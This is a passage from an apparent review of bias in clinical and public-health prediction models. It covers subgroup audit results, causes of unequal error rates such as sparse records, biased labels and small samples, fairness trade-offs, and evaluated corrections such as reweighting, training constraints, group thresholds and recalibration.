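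Language has a clearer effect in intensive care. In the SOFA-2 study, the AUC was 0.73 for patients who did not speak English and 0.77 for those who did. The score's calibration was similar for both groups.

Results for language models vary too much to support a general claim. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) tested whether adding a detail about the patient changed the urgency rating. In one set-up, saying the patient needed an interpreter or did not speak English made the rating more urgent in 17% of cases, compared with 5% for saying the patient spoke English. In another, the two figures were the same. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* compared prompts in Polish and English. Some models diagnosed substantially better in English, while others showed little difference.

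### People in poorer countries

*Predicting pandemics, predicting people* argues that surveillance models are less reliable in low- and middle-income countries, where records are fragmented and many people are offline. This is plausible, but a model's reliability is hard to measure without a good count of cases.

Some larger surveys do allow comparisons within a country. Lee, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating algorithmic fairness of machine learning models*, used data on 55,647 Indian adults aged 45 and over. Their model identified 84% of overweight people in the fifth of households that spent the most, but only 37% in the fifth that spent the least. It also wrongly flagged 49% of people in the top fifth who were not overweight, compared with 8% in the bottom fifth.

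Overweight was more common among richer people, so a single threshold would produce much of this difference. But the scores of people with and without the condition also overlapped more in the poorest fifth and among members of scheduled tribes and castes (historically disadvantaged groups that Indian law recognises), and changing the threshold would not reduce that overlap.

The more serious failure for poor Indians may be that the same type of model found only 15% of underweight people. Its sensitivity was low in every group, which looks fair, but almost a third of underweight people belonged to the poorest fifth. That fifth would therefore lose the most from a screening programme that relied on the model.

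### Sexual and gender minorities in disease surveillance

In *Que(e)rying artificial intelligence use for infectious disease surveillance*, Racine (2025) notes that outbreaks from HIV/AIDS to COVID-19 have disproportionately affected sexual and gender minorities. Racine argues on ethical grounds, without auditing error rates, that AI surveillance could stigmatise these groups or leave them out, and that work on algorithmic fairness has largely omitted their perspectives. The proposed remedies include examining how these systems reproduce inequality and giving the people affected a part in governing them.

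An audit for bias by sexual orientation or gender identity would have been nearly impossible during the COVID-19 pandemic. More than a year into it, only five US states had collected COVID-19 data on either, according to *Still in the Dark Regarding the Public Health Impact of COVID-19*.

Federal surveys offered more information. They increasingly asked about sexual orientation, and later gender identity, from the early 2000s until 2024, according to the Williams Institute, a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles. Such surveys can estimate how common an illness is, but they can't show which cases an outbreak algorithm missed.

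Collecting more data on sexual orientation and gender identity also carries a risk of misuse, which is smaller for data on age or sex. *State-Level Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity Data Practices* (UCLA Center for Health Policy Research, 2026) covers both how states gather this information and how others might misuse it. The risk is realistic, since school software has outed pupils. People can therefore have good reason to withhold the information needed to show that a tool is failing their group.

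### Combined traits

Averages for a whole group can hide large differences within it. In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die, using records from the Boston hospital whose data appear in many fairness studies. They divided 4,400 hospital stays into 30 combinations of ethnicity, sex and insurance. They had already retrained the final part of the model on equal numbers from each combination.

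| Patients | Deaths | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All Black patients | 41 | 80.5% |
| Black women with Medicare | 18 | 94.4% |
| Black women with other insurance, not Medicaid | 5 | 40.0% |
| All White patients | 304 | 74.7% |

In an audit by race alone, the model would appear to have served Black patients slightly better than White patients. The breakdown suggests that it worked very well for some Black women and badly for others. But the 40% is two deaths out of five, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 77%. A few of the 30 combinations are also likely to look extreme by chance.

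The false positive rates are based on more patients. Among women whose ethnicity the hospital listed as "Other", the model wrongly flagged 37.1% of survivors with Medicare and 21.1% of those with other insurance. The average for everyone in that ethnic category was 28.2%. Medicare mostly covers people aged 65 and over, so the difference between the insurance groups may reflect age more than insurance. The SOFA-2 score also had a lower AUC for Medicare patients (0.73) than for those with private insurance (0.81) or Medicaid (0.82).

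Two other studies found differences by race or ethnicity combined with sex. In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Epic's end-of-life score had lower sensitivity for Hispanic cancer inpatients, and it was lowest for Hispanic men. In *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025), language models gave White men the least urgent emergency priority overall. On a scale where lower numbers are more urgent, GPT-4o-mini's average rating was 3.05 for White men and 2.38 for Native Hawaiian women.

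Dividing patients this finely soon leaves too few in each group to measure. The typical combination of traits in the Boston data had about 45 patients and five deaths. Liu and colleagues found that researchers seldom consider combined traits, so the groups at greatest risk may not appear in any published table.

### Results that run the other way

Some tools work as well or better for groups that researchers expect them to fail. In *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, models of childhood obesity were slightly more accurate for African American children and those on Medicaid. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes a study of 112,077 patients who had surgery for bowel cancer. Models that predicted readmission met a common fairness test for Black patients compared with White patients, and failed it only for patients listed as "Other" race.

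A model can score higher for one group without serving that group better. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (Ladhania, Ho and colleagues, 2026) examines a Michigan model that predicts who will keep using opioids after surgery. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients. The Black patients varied more in illness and neighbourhood disadvantage, and a more varied group is easier to rank. When the researchers compared them with White patients of similar age, health and circumstances, the gap shrank from 0.07 to about 0.04 and was no longer statistically significant.

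The largest favourable result comes from Brazil. In *Reducing inequalities using an unbiased machine learning approach to identify births*, Ramos, Caldieraro and colleagues (2025) linked records of 8.8 million births to deaths within 28 days. Their best model ranked newborns by the risk of a preventable death, and the 5% ranked at highest risk included 85% of those deaths. They then checked whether the mix of mothers was the same among the deaths in that 5% as among all preventable deaths.

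| Mothers | Share of all preventable deaths | Share of those the model found |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white | 70.25% | 69.93% |
| Less educated | 24.45% | 23.81% |
| Underage | 8.32% | 8.43% |
| Single | 49.26% | 49.27% |

Ramos and colleagues found no statistically significant difference for any group and concluded that the model was unbiased. This is nearly right, but their figures imply that the model identified 83% of deaths among babies of less educated mothers and 86% among other babies. Their test understates the evidence for this gap because it compares the deaths the model identified with all deaths as if they were separate samples, when the first group makes up most of the second. Comparing the two sensitivities directly shows a statistically significant difference. The gap of three percentage points is still small compared with those in many other audits, and there is no clear gap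 for the other three groups.

A larger concern is that the researchers could match only about 79% of death records to a birth and dropped the rest. If those babies' births stayed in the data, the model would have been trained to treat them as survivors. If unmatched deaths were also more common in poor or remote areas, the model could appear fair while failing to identify those babies as at risk.

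## Why do the same failures recur?

Most of the documented failures have a few common causes. Some people are missing from the data or have sparse records, and labels are often less accurate for one group than for another. Developers and auditors also have too few cases from small groups, and most researchers never compare groups. Experiments that isolate single causes suggest that biased labels do more harm than a shortage of training data. Many labels are biased because health care is unequal.

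### Missing people and thin records

A model can't learn from people who are absent from its training data, such as the older voters whom phone-location data missed. *Bias in artificial intelligence algorithms and recommendations for mitigation* gives the example of a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from the records of more than 700,000 US veterans. Over 90% were men, and the average age was 62. The data could have included up to about 70,000 women, so the model might work well for older women, but its reliability is more doubtful for younger women, who would have been rare in the data.

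Other people are in the data but have gaps in their records because they get less care. This may be why the suicide-death models did so badly for patients with no recorded race. Most research uses race or insurance as a stand-in for access to care. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) measured access directly for 134,513 participants in All of Us, a US government research programme that links surveys to health records. More than half said they had delayed care or had trouble affording it in the past year.

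The researchers checked whether conditions that participants reported also appeared in their records. For 29 of 37 conditions, the record was significantly more likely to lack the diagnosis if the person had delayed care or struggled to pay for it. The differences were modest. Among people who reported high blood pressure, for example, the diagnosis was missing for 47% of those who had these problems and 41% of those who didn't.

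Even people with good access to care had many gaps in their records, partly because the All of Us research programme gets most records from the organisation that enrolled the participant. In *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program*, Yang, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) compared the programme's records with insurance claims for 246,128 participants. About 59% of the diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions came from months in which only one of the two sources had recorded anything. A gap in a hospital's records may therefore mean the patient was treated elsewhere.

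Zink and colleagues then trained a model to predict who would get a diabetes diagnosis within two years. Its sensitivity was 66.4% for people with good access, 58.2% for those with cost problems and 57.0% for those who had delayed care. AUC did not differ significantly. When the researchers added participants' self-reported conditions to the inputs, sensitivity for people with cost problems rose to 69.4%. Nothing else had changed, so missing entries probably caused much of the gap.

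The size of the gap is uncertain. The published confidence intervals extend less than one percentage point either side of the original sensitivities, which seems much too narrow. Only about 310 of the 52,046 people in this part of the study (0.6%) developed diabetes, so a nine-point gap between groups could be due to chance. The gain for people with cost problems may amount to about 15 more cases found. The diabetes labels also came from the same incomplete records, so anyone with undiagnosed diabetes counted as healthy.

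### Labels that err more for one group

Developers often label untested patients as negative. If doctors test one group less, more of its true cases are mislabeled, and a model trained on those labels learns to underestimate the group's risk. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, call such differences in testing rates "disparate censorship". Recording suicides as deaths of undetermined intent has a similar effect.

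The same three researchers later worked with others to measure testing rates in emergency departments (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024, *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*). They paired visits by Black and White patients of the same age and sex who had the same complaint and urgency score. The matched sample had 94,320 visits at a Boston hospital and 141,510 at the University of Michigan. The table shows White patients' testing rate minus Black patients', in percentage points.

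| Test | Boston | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Metabolic panel (blood chemistry) | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Blood culture (for infection) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Troponin (for heart damage) | −2.1 | −2.2 |

Before matching, the gap for blood counts in Boston was 9.1 points, so differences in age, sex, complaint and urgency explained most of it. The remaining gaps are small but can still affect training labels. In Boston, 10.3% of White patients had a blood culture, compared with 9.5% of Black patients. If the missing cultures would have been positive as often as the others, a model of serious infection would be trained on about 8% too few positive labels for Black patients. A model of heart damage might have the opposite problem, because Black patients had more troponin tests. The study did not evaluate any models or examine why doctors ordered each test.

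Differences in testing can be much larger when doctors already suspect that one group is at risk. In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) studied chronic kidney disease in UK health records. Patients with diabetes had about ten times the odds of having a urine test for kidney damage in any six-month period. This is sensible care, but because people without diabetes are tested less, their kidney disease often goes unrecorded until it is advanced.

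The researchers used the timing and severity of test results to estimate how many people without diabetes would have had a diagnosis if doctors had tested them as often as people with diabetes. For every 100 diagnoses that an ordinary model predicted in this group, they estimated 155 under equal testing. After they retrained the model on corrected labels, the figure fell to 101. Nobody can observe what would have happened under equal testing, so both figures depend on assumptions, including that the tests are never wrong. The same method could estimate the effect of unequal testing by sex, ethnicity or income.

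Software can also introduce errors into labels. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) cites a study in which the accuracy of algorithms that identify pneumonia and sepsis in health records varied by gender, race and ethnicity. A developer who used these algorithms to label training data would build those differences into the new model.

Wrong labels do not always produce a biased model. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive medical images as negative, trained models on data from both groups and tested them on correct labels. Performance on the mislabelled groups mostly recovered, because the models learned the right pattern from the other group's images. The harm depended on whether a model could tell the groups apart, since a model that can may learn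 a separate, wrong rule for the mislabelled group. Health records often include race or close proxies for it, which makes the groups easy to tell apart.

### Signals that mean different things

A model treats an input as carrying the same information whoever it comes from. On Facebook, more frequent use of "I" was associated with depression among White users but not among Black users. Measuring devices can also introduce such differences. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, cite a study in which a pulse oximeter reading of at least 92% concealed dangerously low blood oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in White patients.

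Clinicians' notes can have the same problem. *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence* cites a study in which Black patients had 2.54 times the odds of having at least one negative description in their notes. If clinicians use such descriptions more readily for Black patients, a model that uses the notes could treat the clinician's attitude as a fact about the patient.

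More data from the affected group may not help. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a model's error in each group into three parts:

- Noise is error that remains because the inputs do not contain enough information. Reducing it requires new inputs, such as a better blood-oxygen measurement.
- Variance is error from having a small training sample, which would have produced a different model if it had happened to include other people. More examples reduce it.
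- Bias, in this narrow statistical sense, is error from a model too simple to fit the group. A more flexible model can reduce it.

A gap between groups can come from any of these causes, so recruiting more people will not always close it. In the Facebook study, training on Black users' posts did not help, which suggests the problem was noise more than variance.

### Training for the average and moving to new places

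Developers usually train a model to minimise its average error across everyone in the data. If 9,000 people belong to one group and 1,000 to another, a change that corrects 90 predictions in the larger group and introduces 50 errors in the smaller one lowers the average error, so training will favour it. The error rate falls by one percentage point in the larger group and rises by five in the smaller. VHA's method of choosing inputs for REACH VET could have excluded military sexual trauma in the same way.

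The largest group does not always get the best predictions. Chen and colleagues trained a model on the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients in Boston to predict who would die in hospital. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and white patients made up 70.8%. Black patients had a much higher error rate than Hispanic patients, even though the two groups died about as often (10.9% of Black patients and 10.3% of Hispanic patients).

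Some of these gaps narrowed as the training set grew. The researchers measured this effect more fully when they used US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. Increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 reduced the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. They estimated that a gap of about four percentage points would remain however much data they added.

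A model also learns local habits, such as which codes clinicians use and whom they test. *Predicting pandemics, predicting people* notes that models often become less reliable when they are moved between hospitals or countries. This happened to Vanderbilt's suicide-risk model at the Indian Health Service unit. The problem can affect anyone, as poor results at a mostly White hospital system in Massachusetts showed. The drop in reliability becomes a bias against a group if developers build models mainly in places where few of its members live, and hospitals elsewhere use them without local testing.

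### Too few cases to train a model or audit it

If a condition affects 1% of people, a group of 3,000 has about 30 cases. If 10% of those cases have some warning sign in their records, that is three people, and by chance it could easily have been none or six. A model trained on this group alone might ignore the sign or give it far too much weight. If the developer combines the group with a larger one, the model will mostly reflect the larger group.

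The same shortage makes an audit inconclusive. The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of true cases, not the number of people. If a tool finds a share *s* of *n* cases, the 95% confidence interval is roughly *s* ± 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). The table shows this interval for a tool that finds 60% of cases.

| True cases in the group | People needed, at a 1% base rate | 95% confidence interval for sensitivity |
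|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30,000 | 54% to 66% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 50% to 70% |
| 30 | 3,000 | 42% to 78% |

With 30 cases, an auditor can't tell a tool that misses a quarter of cases from one that misses more than half. Cutting the number of cases to a tenth makes the confidence interval about three times as wide. This is why Coley and colleagues could estimate only very roughly how sensitive the models predicting suicide death were for Black patients.

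Comparing two groups takes even more people, because both estimates are uncertain. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) provides formulas for planning such a comparison. Using these formulas, an audit needs about 770 cases, split almost equally between the groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 50% sensitivity. At a base rate of 1%, that means about 77,000 people. In the paper's example, on income prediction, testing for a gap in sensitivity took about 1.6 times as many people as testing whether a model flagged the same share of each group. An auditor with limited data may be tempted to compare only the shares flagged, which does not show whom the tool missed.

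Doctors may also have to read individual records to confirm who had the condition. According to *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, medical audits often have a small labelled dataset and a much larger unlabelled one. A hospital with millions of records may therefore have only a few dozen confirmed cases in a minority group.

When the data are this sparse, an audit's result can depend on what the auditor assumes. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) compares an optimist, who presumes a model is fair until the data show otherwise, with a pessimist, who presumes it is unfair. For a very small group, there is rarely enough data to overturn either presumption. Most published audits use the optimist's presumption, since they report a gap only if it is statistically significant. Failures are therefore least likely to be documented for the groups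 most likely to get a poor model.

### Why a tool can't pass every fairness test

Some gaps would remain even with perfect records and millions of cases. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 50% and a false negative rate of 40% in each of two groups of 10,000 people, and the condition affects 10% of one group and 5% of the other.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 1,000 | 500 |
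| Cases found | 600 | 300 |
| False positives | 600 | 300 |
| People without the condition | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 3.2% |

The tool finds 60% of the cases in each group. A PPV of 50% means one false positive for every case found, so there are 600 false positives in the first group and 300 in the second. Dividing these by the number of people without the condition in each group gives different false positive rates.

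The general formula follows from the same steps. In a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, the tool finds *Np*(1 − FNR) cases. For each one, it produces (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing by the *N*(1 − *p*) people without the condition gives:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and the false negative rate are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must differ too. Equalising them means giving up one of the other two equalities. Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 3.2% while keeping PPV at 50% would limit the tool to finding about 280 of that group's 1,000 cases. Raising the second group's rate to 6.7% while still finding 300 cases would produce about 630 false positives and reduce PPV to 32%.

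Chouldechova (2016) derived this formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a US score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The score was about equally well calibrated for Black and White defendants, but it rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk, compared with 23% of White defendants who did not. Recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, so some difference in error rates was unavoidable.

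In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores without a threshold. They considered three requirements: calibration within each group, the same average score for true cases in both groups, and the same average score for non-cases in both groups. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It can approximately meet all three only if one of those conditions approximately holds. The proof applies to any way of assigning risk, so replacing the algorithm with a doctor would not avoid the conflict.

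This result does not excuse every gap. For example, differences in base rates did not force the care-management score to rank sick Black patients too low. The formula also relies on the recorded base rate, which may be wrong. Suppose the true base rate were 10% in both groups in the table, but doctors had diagnosed only half of the second group's cases. An auditor would see the same figures and might attribute the difference in false positive rates to a difference in how common the disease is. But some of the second group's 300 false positives would be people with undiagnosed illness.

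### Why the failures go unseen

Many researchers never look for gaps between groups. *Machine Learning Used in Communicable Disease Control*, a scoping review published in February 2026, examined 209 studies that applied machine learning to infectious disease in public health. Only 18 considered bias, and 11 of those tried to reduce it. Of the 18, only nine dealt with bias related to age, sex, ethnicity or socioeconomic status. The rest dealt with other problems, such as measurement error, or did not specify the type of bias.

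The review lists the 18 studies twice, once as a group and once by type of bias, but only three reference numbers appear in both lists, so readers can't tell exactly which studies it counted. Its search ended on July 15, 2022, and 177 of the 209 studies concerned COVID-19, so it mostly describes research done in the rush of the pandemic. Practice may have improved since. Some of the neglect also comes from the task itself, because researchers who forecast a country's total cases can't compare groups unless the case counts are broken down by group.

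More recent Dutch research shows little sign of improvement. Altamirano, Vreeken and Ghebreab (2025), in *Machine Learning and Public Health*, reviewed 35 studies published between 2021 and early 2025. Thirty-one never mentioned fairness, 30 did not report sensitive traits such as ethnicity or disability, and none compared error rates between groups. Yet 23 described their sampling and missing data reasonably fully. Researchers were often careful about data quality but did not ask whether gaps in the data affected some people more than others.

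The sample may not represent all Dutch research because Altamirano and colleagues selected studies from the top results of two Google Scholar searches. Only two of the models were in use, so most could not yet have harmed patients. The omission still matters because a health agency that adopted one of the unused models would have no subgroup results to consult.

An audit can also miss a real gap. Roy and colleagues point out that an audit may find no gap because none exists, because the auditor examined the wrong inputs or because the group was too small. They tested a method for diagnosing the cause of a gap on synthetic data, where they knew the right answer. It was correct in all 144 controlled tests. When they gave it the wrong list of proxies, it failed to identify any of the 48 gaps that the model itself had caused, and its output gave no sign of a problem.

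People who use a tool every day also notice false alarms more readily than missed cases, as in TB screening. A sick patient the tool does not flag gets no follow-up, and nobody may connect a later hospital stay with the low score.

### Poor data, a poor target or unequal health care?

The usual explanation for these failures is that the training data contain too few people from the affected group. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested this explanation against two alternatives. In seven datasets, they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, changed some of that group's positive labels to negative, or varied how well the other inputs revealed group membership. They left the test data unaltered so they could measure the effect of each change, alone and combined.

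Removing people from the data did less harm than the researchers expected from earlier work. Wrong labels did more harm, especially when the inputs also revealed who belonged to the group. This fits the experiment on mislabelled medical images, in which the harm depended on whether the model could tell the groups apart. But only two of the seven datasets were medical, one of chest X-rays and the other of skin conditions. The amounts of each bias are also hard to compare, because nobody knows whether removing half of a group is as realistic as mislabelling half of its cases.

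Evidence from a health tool in use also suggests that the choice of target contributes to bias. Changing only the label that the care-management algorithm was trained to predict removed most of its bias, so the bias could be reduced before health care itself became fairer.

Poor data better explains the failures where the model lacked information it needed. In the diabetes study, patients' own reports supplied information that was missing from the records and that a different label could not have provided. Adding these reports largely closed the difference in sensitivity.

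Unequal care made cost a misleading label and left some people in the diabetes study with sparse records. It also limits how much a better label can help, because a count of recorded conditions leaves out undiagnosed ones. Even with equal care, pulse oximeters would still overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin, phone data would miss people without smartphones, and small groups would have too few cases.

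The three explanations therefore overlap, since unequal care often enters a model through a bad label or sparse records. Unequal care explains why so many failures affect the same groups. The choice of label also helps explain why two tools built from the same records can differ so much in fairness. None of these studies measures how much each cause contributes to the errors of a single tool in use, so developers still have to investigate each gap separately.

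## Which corrections have worked?

Changing the label can remove much of a tool's bias. Adding predicted illness to the care-management algorithm's cost label removed 84% of the gap in chronic conditions between Black and White patients with the same score. Developers who have no better label can reweight or add training data, limit error gaps during training, or recalibrate scores or set thresholds separately for each group. Each method can sharply reduce the gap it targets, but doing so often makes another result worse. There is little evidence on these corrections, and nearly all of it comes from research models. *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models*, a scoping review, found only seven studies that tried to correct existing models or datasets.

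### Reweighting postpartum depression records

Reweighting (also called reweighing) is for data in which group and outcome are linked in a way the model should not learn, for example because doctors diagnose one group less often. Each person in the training data gets a weight:

weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the outcome) / share of people with both

Suppose a dataset has 500 Black women and 500 White women, and doctors have recorded postpartum depression in 50 of the Black women and 100 of the White. If diagnosis were unrelated to race, each group would have 75 cases. Each Black woman with a diagnosis therefore gets a weight of 75/50, or 1.5, and each White woman with one gets 75/100, or 0.75. Women without a diagnosis get weights close to 1. The model then learns as if depression were equally common in both groups.

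Park, Hu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models*, using the US Medicaid records of 573,634 women and girls who gave birth between 2014 and 2018. After adjustment for other risks, White women's odds of a recorded postpartum depression diagnosis were 2.06 times those of Black women, and their odds of using mental health services were 1.37 times as high. The table shows results for logistic regression. A ratio of 1 means the model flagged the same share of Black and White women, and a negative gap means it had lower sensitivity for Black women. The service-use figures for the uncorrected and reweighted models come from *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*.

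| | Depression: ratio flagged | Depression: sensitivity gap | Service use: ratio flagged | Service use: sensitivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.31 | −19 points | 0.45 | −11 points |
| Race removed | 0.61 | −5 points | 0.63 | −4 points |
| Reweighting | 0.79 | +2 points | 0.85 | −2 points |

Removing race from the model reduced bias, but reweighting did better on every measure. Park and colleagues also tested Prejudice Remover, which penalises a model during training for relying on race, and it too reduced bias more than removing race did.

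Whether reweighting made the model more accurate depends on why Black women had fewer diagnoses. If doctors overlooked their depression, the reweighted model is probably more accurate, but if Black women really had less depression, it will overestimate their risk relative to White women's. Reweighting also can't identify the women whom doctors overlooked, because it gives more weight to Black women with a diagnosis, whose records may be quite different. An audit would count undiagnosed women as non-cases, so the two-point gap does not show how many women with undiagnosed depression the model missed.

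In *Preparing for the bedside*, researchers getting a similar model ready for use in a US health system also note that the recorded rate of postpartum depression at their medical centre probably reflected who got treatment rather than who was ill. They tried five corrections, three of which used reweighting.

A screening questionnaire may provide a better label than a diagnosis. Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, trained models on 19,430 patients to predict who would score above the cutoff on such a questionnaire. These models missed a smaller share of cases among racial and ethnic minority patients than among other patients, the reverse of the original pattern in the Medicaid data. The label may not explain the reversal, because the two studies also differed in other ways. The newer models were also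 weak, with average AUCs of 0.60 to 0.64.

Some reported successes may partly be products of the correction method itself. *Assessing machine learning for fair prediction of ADHD in school pupils* used reweighting to correct for ethnicity and first language. The ratio of favourable outcomes between groups rose from 0.60 to about 1 for logistic regression and from 0.15 to about 1 for a random forest, with AUCs of 0.88 and 0.86. But the weights are designed to make the recorded outcome equally common in both groups. If the ratio was calculated on weighted data, a value of 1 would show only that the weights were applied correctly.

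### Adding the right examples

More data can help when a model was trained on too few people from a group. *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* describes software that identifies skin burns. It was 83.4% accurate when trained on images of African patients and tested on White patients, and 87.5% accurate the other way round. Training on both sets raised accuracy to 99.5%. This shows the danger of leaving a group out altogether, but is weaker evidence of how much a developer would gain by increasing a group's share from, say, 5% to 10%.

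The type of examples a developer adds can matter more than the number. The same review includes a study of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in which diagnostic accuracy differed by 12.5 percentage points between groups. Adding synthetic images chosen for the appearance of the retina reduced the gap to 7.5 points, while adding images chosen for signs of the disease reduced it to 0.5. The training data may mainly have lacked images of diseased eyes from one group, rather than images from that group in general. A similar shortage could explain why synthetic records did not reliably help women in the liver-disease study, where most of the added women were healthy.

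Developers can also build a separate model for each group, which helps if the same input means different things in different groups. Afrose, Song and colleagues found that such models predicted death and cancer survival better for minority patients. But each group needs enough cases to train on, and a model trained only on Black Facebook users' posts was no better at predicting depression in them.

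### Three corrections for opioid treatment models

Medicines such as methadone greatly reduce deaths among people with opioid use disorder, but many patients stop treatment early. A model that predicts who will drop out could help clinics decide whom to offer reminders, counselling or transport. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues trained four types of model on 366,825 US outpatient treatment episodes from 2015 to 2019.

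Every model's false positive rate (the share of patients flagged among those who did not drop out) was 25 to 30 percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients, although recorded dropout rates differed by only seven points (60% for Black patients and 53% for White patients). Leaving race, ethnicity and other sensitive traits out of the models did not close the gap in false positive rates.

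The researchers tried reweighting and two other methods:

- **A constraint during training** addresses the tendency of ordinary training to favour the average. The developer sets the largest acceptable gap in error rates. The software then trains the model repeatedly, changing the weights after each round to bring the gap within that limit. The final tool chooses at random among the models from different rounds, so two patients with identical records could get different results.
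- **Separate thresholds** need no retraining. They suit a model that ranks people well within each group but gives one group higher scores overall.

The table shows the gap in false positive rates between Black and White patients, in percentage points.

| Correction | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7 | 25.3 | 26.8 | 28.3 |
| Reweighting | 1.4 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
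| Constraint during training | 1.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 | Not tested |
| Separate thresholds | 0.6 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 19.9 |

All three methods worked well on the first three models, and reweighting also worked on the neural network. Wang and colleagues suspect that separate thresholds did little for the neural network because its scores clustered near 0 and 1. The AUCs were broadly similar across racial groups, so the models' main problem was that Black patients' scores were too high overall, which reweighting and separate thresholds can change. The tuberculosis software was harder to fix because it confused old scars with active disease.

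None of the corrections changed overall accuracy by much more than one percentage point when the models predicted dropout. They reduced accuracy more when the models predicted who would stay in treatment for more than 180 days. Setting separate thresholds by age reduced logistic regression's accuracy from 64% to 57%, which is lower than the 61% achieved by predicting that nobody would stay that long.

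Some of the apparent false alarms may have been patients who did leave treatment early. The researchers did not count patients as dropouts if the clinic expelled them for breaking its rules, or if they went to jail or died. If clinics expelled Black patients more often, or more of them went to jail, this could explain some of the false alarms among them. None of the three corrections would detect this, because they all treat the dropout label as true.

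### Recalibration by group

Recalibration corrects scores that are consistently too high or too low for a group, for example because the group's disease rate differs from that of the cohort used to build the score. In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) applied recalibration to the Pooled Cohort Equations for heart disease and to FRAX, which predicts bone fractures. Each test used the records of more than a million patients, with subgroups defined by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history.

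The heart and fracture scores were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for many subgroups. The correction finds groups whose average prediction differs from their actual rate of disease, adjusts their scores and repeats until the differences are small. It reduced the variance in calibration across subgroups by 98.8% for the heart score and 94.3% for the fracture score. The standard deviation fell to about a ninth of its original size for the heart score and about a quarter for the fracture score.

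The improvement can also last when the population changes. Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, applied a similar correction and tested the models on populations that differed by place and time or by migration. On average, the correction still reduced calibration error by 71.8% and its variance by 70.7%. Developers still need to keep checking their models, and Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, cite Britain's QRISK heart scores, which have needed repeated updates as patients and records changed.

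However, better calibration does not necessarily mean fairer error rates. Roy and colleagues tested this in KAISEN, their July 2026 audit study. They generated three sets of synthetic patients for each of 16 diseases, which gave 48 runs, and compared people with different types of insurance. They measured unfairness as the largest difference between any two groups in either sensitivity or false positive rate.

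| | No correction | Recalibration by group | Recalibration and separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap in error rates | 51 points | 52 points | 22 points |
| Runs in which the gap narrowed | – | 19 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Runs in which calibration improved | – | 33 of 48 | 33 of 48 |

Recalibration alone widened the gap in 28 runs and left it unchanged in one. Its average effect was close to zero, so the study shows that recalibration is an unreliable way to make error rates fairer, not that it usually makes them less fair.

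Recalibration can widen the gap in missed cases between groups even when it works as intended. Suppose a clinic flags everyone with a score above 20%, and one group's scores are all too high. Recalibration makes the scores match the group's disease rate, but it might also lower a sick person's score from 25% to 15%, so the tool no longer flags that person. If the tool already missed more cases in that group than in others, the gap grows.

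The success of separate thresholds in every run is less surprising, because the researchers chose them to minimise this gap, although they tested them on different patients. The researchers had also built known faults into the synthetic data. The results show how the methods can behave, but not how much any real group of patients would benefit.

The right correction depends on how people use the score. Roy and colleagues prioritized missed cases for readmission and sepsis alerts. They prioritized calibration for predictions of death because doctors and families use the predicted probability itself when they discuss care.

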